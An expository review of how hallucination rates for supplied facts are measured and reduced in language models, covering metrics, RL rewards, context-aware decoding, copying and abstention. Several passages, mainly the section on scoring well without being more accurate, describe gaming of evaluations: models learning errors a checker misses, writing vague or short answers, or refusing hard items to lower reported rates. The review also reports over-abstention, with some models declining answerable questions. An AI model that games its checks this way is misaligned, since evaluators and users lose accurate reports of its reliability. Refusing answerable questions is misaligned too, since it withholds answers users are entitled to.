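Some published "hallucination rates" don't measure hallucination in any of these senses. In PRISM, Wu and colleagues define the rate as 100 minus a model's score on each task. The tasks include writing a reply without commas, so an entirely true reply that contains a comma raises the rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest overall rate of 24 models, 13.9%, but this rate is weak evidence of how often it gets supplied facts wrong.

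Some tests of general knowledge instead divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined to answer. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 8 wrong and declines 2 then has a hallucination rate of 80%. This is a reasonable way to measure whether a model declines to answer rather than answering wrongly, but a reader who sees only the 80% would badly misjudge how often the model is wrong.

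### Scoring well without being more accurate

A model can easily avoid unsupported claims by saying almost nothing. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is fully supported by the financial report, but it is useless because it doesn't explain the fall. The FACTS test rejects such answers only if its judges notice that something important is missing.

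Per-answer scores favor shorter answers, even when they are useful. If a model gets 95% of its claims right and errors are independent, an answer with five claims has a 77% chance of being fully supported, compared with 36% for an answer with twenty. A developer could therefore raise a per-answer score by training the model to write less, without making its claims any more accurate. Vectara publishes the average length of each model's summaries, which makes this easier to spot.

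A model can also lower its hallucination rate in Vectara's figures by refusing hard articles, because Vectara leaves refusals out of the rate. Suppose a model summarises 100 articles and hallucinates in 10. If it refused the 20 hardest articles, and those had caused 8 of the 10 hallucinations, its rate would fall from 10% to 2.5%. Readers would see fewer errors, but they would also lose 12 good summaries. Vectara reports how often each model answers, and its charts of the top models include only those that answer at least 95% of the time.

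Optimising for the checker is harder to detect. Suppose 20% of a model's drafts contain an unsupported claim, and a checker catches 80% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. The developer has the model redraft until the checker accepts an answer. If each draft is independent, 5% of the accepted answers will still contain an unsupported claim, down from 20%, but a leaderboard using the same checker would show 0%. Training a model on the checker's verdicts could have a similar effect, because the model can learn to write the kinds of errors the checker misses. FACTS keeps some of its test questions private so developers can't train on the answers, but its judges are commercial models that anyone can use.

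## What makes models apply supplied facts more reliably?

Developers can reduce these errors at four points: when they choose training examples, when they reward a model's answers in further training, while the model picks each word, and when it produces its final text. The first three make the right value more likely, but only the last can guarantee it, and only for facts that software can copy directly from the record.

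### Cleaner training examples

The people who wrote the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations often ignored the passage in front of them, and models trained on their replies did the same. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) therefore paid trained workers to rewrite the replies for *FaithDial*. If the passage didn't contain an answer, the new reply had to say so. The workers edited 21,447 replies, about 85% of those in the conversations used. In one original conversation, a user who is afraid of sharks asks whether the other speaker surfs, and the reply is an enthusiastic yes. The edited reply says that a bot can't surf, then adds information about surfing from the passage.

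Dziri and colleagues trained one T5 model on the original data and another on the edited data, and human judges rated 200 replies from each. The judges found hallucinations in 55.8% of the first model's replies and 23.2% of the second's. A classifier trained on the same edited data put the second figure at only 4.3%, probably because replies in the edited style looked like its examples of supported text.

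The benefit carried over to TopicalChat, another set of conversations. The model trained on FaithDial hallucinated in 41.0% of its replies there, compared with 71.4% for a model trained on TopicalChat. But judges found the FaithDial model's replies less cooperative (3.07 against 3.53 on a scale from 1 to 4) and less engaging.

Editing thousands of replies by hand is slow and removes only one source of the habit. When a model must recall facts from memory, developers can also limit the fine-tuning data to facts the model already knows, as Becker and colleagues did.

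### Rewarding supported answers

Fixed examples don't show a model which of its own sentences are wrong. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same request, a program gives each a reward r, and training makes the better answers more likely. A common version, GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

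Suppose a model writes four descriptions of Lind, three with Tartu and one with Uppsala, and a checker gives 1 point to each correct description and 0 to the wrong one. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct description has an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73, so training strongly discourages "Uppsala".

What the model learns depends on what the reward counts. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a checker split each answer into T claims and found that web pages supported F of them. The reward was

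reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

The first term rewards support and the second rewards detail. B is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* tried several weights on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
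| Support only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Support and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

In the second and third rows, the model had learned to add true statements that were less relevant to the question, so these results would look like successes if only claims were counted. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes said he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the preference term fixed most of this but lowered support by a point or two. No people checked the results, and the same kind of checker provided both the reward and the final score, so some of the gain may be specific to that checker.

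An all-or-nothing reward has a different side effect, which is shorter answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gave an answer 1 point if a checker found no contradiction between it and a set of web pages, and 0 otherwise. Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from 30.0 claims on average to 13.6. The number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after), so nearly everything the model dropped was wrong or unsupported. Over two sets of long answers, the share of incorrect claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%.

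A reward based on the share of supported claims did almost as well in the same study, at 40.6%, but it lowered the model's score on a test of general chat from 54.7 to 42.2 because the model began to write in vague generalities. The all-or-nothing reward left that score almost unchanged, at 53.9. This result depended on a penalty for moving too far from the original model. When the penalty was too weak, the model learned to avoid contradictions by writing brief, uninformative answers.

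Chen and colleagues' model also learned to abstain. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it declined to answer 55.2% of the questions. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and correct ones from about 20% to 18%. When the prompt required a guess, the model was as accurate as before, so it had not lost the answers.

These results concern answers from memory, so they are only indirect evidence about supplied facts. The all-or-nothing reward also penalises only contradictions. If Lind's record has no information about her doctorate, the model could invent one without lowering its reward.

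Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, trained models to follow a supplied text. They took facts from Wikidata and had GPT-4o write a passage and a question around them. For some passages, they first replaced the fact with a false one, so that a model answering from memory would be wrong. The model wrote a full answer and then a short one. The short answer earned a point if it matched the fact in the passage, and the full answer earned one if the model could work out the short answer from it without seeing the passage.

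Llama 3 8B's average score across 11 tests rose from 57.4 to 73.6. When Si and colleagues rewarded only short answers, the model started copying fragments of the passage even when asked for longer text. GPT-4o rated the quality of that text 23.5 out of 100, compared with 79.7 under the full method. But the reward for full answers doesn't check every claim in them. For example, "Lind works at the University of Tartu and took her doctorate in Oslo" would earn the point for a question about her employer, whether or not the passage supports the claim about Oslo.

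*Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) rewards both supported claims and completeness, which is closer to what a grounded system needs. Support and completeness both improved on two sets of clinical summaries, with fewer omissions. Rewarding only the final answer can weaken the support for a model's reasoning. In *GRACE* (2026), a small Qwen model trained this way gave better answers, but the average support for its reasoning steps fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for supported steps raised that average to 74.6.

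*CTRL-RAG* (2026) rewards an answer that is more likely with the supporting document in the prompt than without it. This uses the probability gap from Bouke's checker as a training signal. The usual alternative, checking claims during training, takes a lot of compute. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* used 32 GPUs just for checking claims.

### Favouring words that depend on the source

Software can also change how the model picks each word, without any training. Context-aware decoding (CAD), which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*, runs the model with the source and without it. It then combines the two logits, which are a word's scores before the model converts them into probabilities:

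new score = (1 + α) × logit with source − α × logit without source

The setting α controls the strength of the effect, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. In terms of probabilities, the new weight of a word is

weight = p(with source) × [p(with source) / p(without source)]^α

Suppose "Tartu" has a probability of 0.45 with Lind's record and 0.02 without it, and "Uppsala" has 0.55 with the record and 0.80 without. With α = 0.5,

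- Tartu: 0.45 × (0.45/0.02)^0.5 ≈ 2.13
- Uppsala: 0.55 × (0.55/0.80)^0.5 ≈ 0.46

If we count only these two words, the new probability of "Tartu" is 2.13/(2.13 + 0.46), or about 0.82. The record makes "Tartu" far more likely and "Uppsala" less likely, and CAD amplifies both changes. With α = 1, the probability of "Tartu" would reach 0.96.

If the record is out of date and Lind has moved to Uppsala, the calculation stays the same because the formula doesn't depend on whether the source is true. The chance of naming her real employer therefore drops from 55% to 18%.

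CAD can also make the correct answer less likely when the record is right and the model already agrees with it. Suppose "Tartu" has a probability of 90% with the record and 85% without it, while "Lund", which the record gives as her birthplace, has 10% with it and 1% without it. Because the record makes "Lund" ten times as likely but barely changes the probability of "Tartu", CAD with α = 0.5 lowers "Tartu" from 90% to about 75%.

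Shi and colleagues tested context-aware decoding (CAD) on questions whose passages contained a substituted answer. LLaMA-30B gave the substituted answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with CAD. On the original passages, CAD raised its accuracy from 23.8% to 34.0%. The largest FLAN-T5 model, whose training had included these questions, gained 4 percentage points on the altered passages and lost 3 on the originals.

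That small loss turns out to matter for newer models. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accept or Repair*, compared several methods on six open models with up to 14 billion parameters. "Altered passages" below are ones that support a false or unexpected answer, and a model scores by giving that answer:

| Method | Altered passages | Ordinary passages | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 | 1.00 |
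| Instruction to use only the passage | 62.5 | 74.6 | 1.03 |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 | 1.18 |
| CAD with that instruction | 69.9 | 71.1 | 1.21 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 | 1.71 |

Context-aware decoding (CAD) raised scores by 7.8 points when the passage contradicted the model's memory and lowered them by 2.1 points when it didn't. On ordinary passages, it turned 12.2% of correct answers into wrong ones. For example, when asked how many games in a row a women's basketball team had won, the model correctly answered 111 without CAD but "two" with it, apparently because the passage mentions the team's "two longest winning streaks". Most documents in a working system probably agree with the model's memory or cover things absent from its training data, so the gain on contradictory passages may not justify the loss on others.

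CAD also needs the model's probabilities for every candidate word, which many commercial services don't provide. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026), which directly raises the scores of words that the source supports, has the same limitation. AARF and other methods that strengthen the evidence inside the network share it, and they also need access to the model's internal state.

### Copying, quoting and abstaining

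After all this, "Uppsala" is less likely but still possible. A developer who can't accept that has to restrict what the system may output:

| Restriction | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software fills in the value from the record | The value matches the chosen field | The wrong field, the wrong person's record, or an error in the record |
| The model may only use phrases from the source | The phrase occurs in the source | It may be about something else |
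| Every claim needs an exact quotation | The quoted words occur in the source | The claim may not follow from them |
| Every claim needs a citation | The reader knows where to look | The cited page may not support the claim |

In the first method, the model writes "Marta Lind, a hydrologist at [employer]" and ordinary software replaces the bracket with "the University of Tartu". Because the value comes from the database, "Uppsala" can't appear unless it is in the record. This method suits product prices, doses and dates. It can't produce a summary, and in many languages an inserted name may need a different ending to fit the sentence. A correctly copied description can also be inappropriate. For example, Kenneth Clarke's record lists "Home Secretary", and a template would insert that title long after he had left the post.

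Restricting the model to phrases from the source is a looser constraint, because it still allows "Lund", which is also in Lind's record. When Lee and colleagues added this step to their method, the average score rose by 1.2 points and token use rose by about 6%.

Quotations and citations make errors easier to find but don't prevent them. Software can quickly confirm that a quotation is exact, and a reader can then judge one sentence instead of a whole document. But a model could quote "born in Lund" to support the claim that Lind works there. Citations are even weaker. Xu and colleagues audited Google's AI Overviews, which cite their sources, and found that 11% of the claims lacked support.

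Abstaining avoids a wrong value only if the model notices that the source doesn't contain the right one. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pairing each question with a passage that answers it and a slightly changed passage that doesn't. The best of 39 models, Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning turned on, correctly decided whether to answer with both passages for 74.7% of the questions. Most models answered too often, and reasoning usually made this worse. Qwen3.6-27B, for example, answered 27.9% of the unanswerable questions without reasoning and 56.6% with it. Olmo 3 7B instead declined too often, answering only 12.2% of the unanswerable questions but declining 48.4% of the answerable ones.

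Training changes how often a model abstains more easily than it improves the model's judgment about when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues found that more examples with answers led to more unsupported answers, and more examples of abstention led to more needless refusals. If the two kinds of example came from different datasets, the model could learn to recognise the dataset instead of the missing information. Every training question Si and colleagues used had an answer in the passage, so their method may well make a model less willing to abstain.

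### Checking and revising a draft

A system can also let the model write freely and then correct the result. Accept-or-Repair, the method in the last row of Lee and colleagues' table, keeps a short answer if it occurs word for word in the passage. Otherwise it tries to replace the answer using CAD, then a similar method that contrasts the prompt with an instruction to ignore the passage. It rejects some replacements that repeat the answer the model gives without the passage.

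The method leaves most answers unchanged, so it improves results on altered passages without CAD's losses on ordinary ones. Of the 24,639 answers that were initially correct on ordinary passages, it changed four to wrong ones. It processes only 71% more tokens than ordinary sampling, even though it can make two extra attempts, because most answers pass the first check.

On passages with a substituted answer, word matching caught 99.5% of the answers that came from memory, while asking the model to check itself caught only about 55%, as did an entailment model. The test favours word matching because the substitution removes the remembered answer from the passage. In Lind's record, word matching would accept "Lund" as her employer. Even so, self-checking is evidently a poor way to decide which answers to revise.

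Word matching also doesn't work for long drafts, which paraphrase and combine facts. These need one of the checkers described earlier, which make errors. In the earlier example, a checker caught 400 of the 500 unsupported claims among 10,000 but wrongly flagged 475 supported ones. Deleting everything flagged would reduce the unsupported share from 5% to 1.1%, but would also remove those 475 supported claims. A checker that catches 75% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 25% of supported ones, which is closer to the results on LLM-AggreFact, would leave 1.7% of the remaining claims unsupported and delete a quarter of the supported claims.

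Rewriting the flagged claims could save some of the good ones, but the rewriting model can make new mistakes, so the system has to check the revision too.

### Support against usefulness

At first, many of these remedies improved support for the text's claims by making the text worse. The simplest ways for a model to avoid unsupported claims are to copy the source, say less, or make only general statements, and models did all three. Even with FaithDial's cleaner data, adding the CTRL dialogue model's control codes to T5 lowered its cooperativeness from 3.63 to 2.55 out of 4 and its hallucination rate only from 23.2% to 20.8%.

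Training can reduce hallucination without making answers less useful. When Dziri and colleagues also trained T5 to distinguish supported replies from hallucinated ones, its hallucination rate fell to 19.9% and its cooperativeness score (3.79) was the highest of any model they tested. The preference term in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* and Si and colleagues' second reward had similar effects. In each case, a dull or irrelevant answer no longer counted as perfect during training.

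*A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents a riskier method. Choosing words more randomly made Llama 2's conversation more varied but lowered its factuality score from 87.0 to 81.5. The method keeps the variety by hiding the source whenever the model is confident without it, and the score recovered to 87.5. The test conversations covered Wikipedia topics that the model had probably read about. In Lind's case, the model is 80% confident that the employer is Uppsala, so the method could hide the record when the model needs it to correct that mistake.

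### Obedience against resistance to a false source

The second conflict is harder to resolve because it concerns what counts as an error. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, a passage says that Ireland seceded from the United Kingdom in 1971. The model answered 1922, and Accept-or-Repair changed this to 1971. The researchers count the change as a successful repair, which is right if the aim is to follow the passage, but a reader who wanted to know when Ireland became independent would count it as an error.

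Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, count the same behaviour as a failure. They adapted 800 questions from existing tests and had annotators write another 200. Each question comes in four versions, with no added context or with context that is misleading, correct or irrelevant. Misleading context lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy from 96.0% to 86.1% and Seed 1.8's from 93.3% to 56.7%.

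Training Llama 3.2 3B only on misleading context made it slightly better at resisting false hints, but its accuracy with correct context collapsed. Sun and colleagues instead trained equally on all four versions. This reduced the share of correct answers that misleading context overturned from 35.0% to 16.3% for Qwen3-4B and from 31.5% to 20.6% for Llama. Neither model lost accuracy on the other three versions.

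This is encouraging for questions that a model can answer on its own. Many of Sun and colleagues' questions involve maths or general knowledge, so the model can detect a hint that doesn't fit. But it can't work out where Marta Lind is employed, so it can't distinguish a wrong record from a right one. The two methods would also push a model in opposite directions on the passage about Ireland, because Sun and colleagues' training rewards the answer that is correct without the added context, while Si and colleagues' training rewards the answer that is correct only according to the altered passage.

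A developer therefore has to decide how far to trust each source. A company might want its model to follow the personnel database even when it contradicts the model's memory, but to rely less on web pages. Stating these preferences in the prompt may not be enough, since the small models in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* usually failed to prefer the source named as primary.
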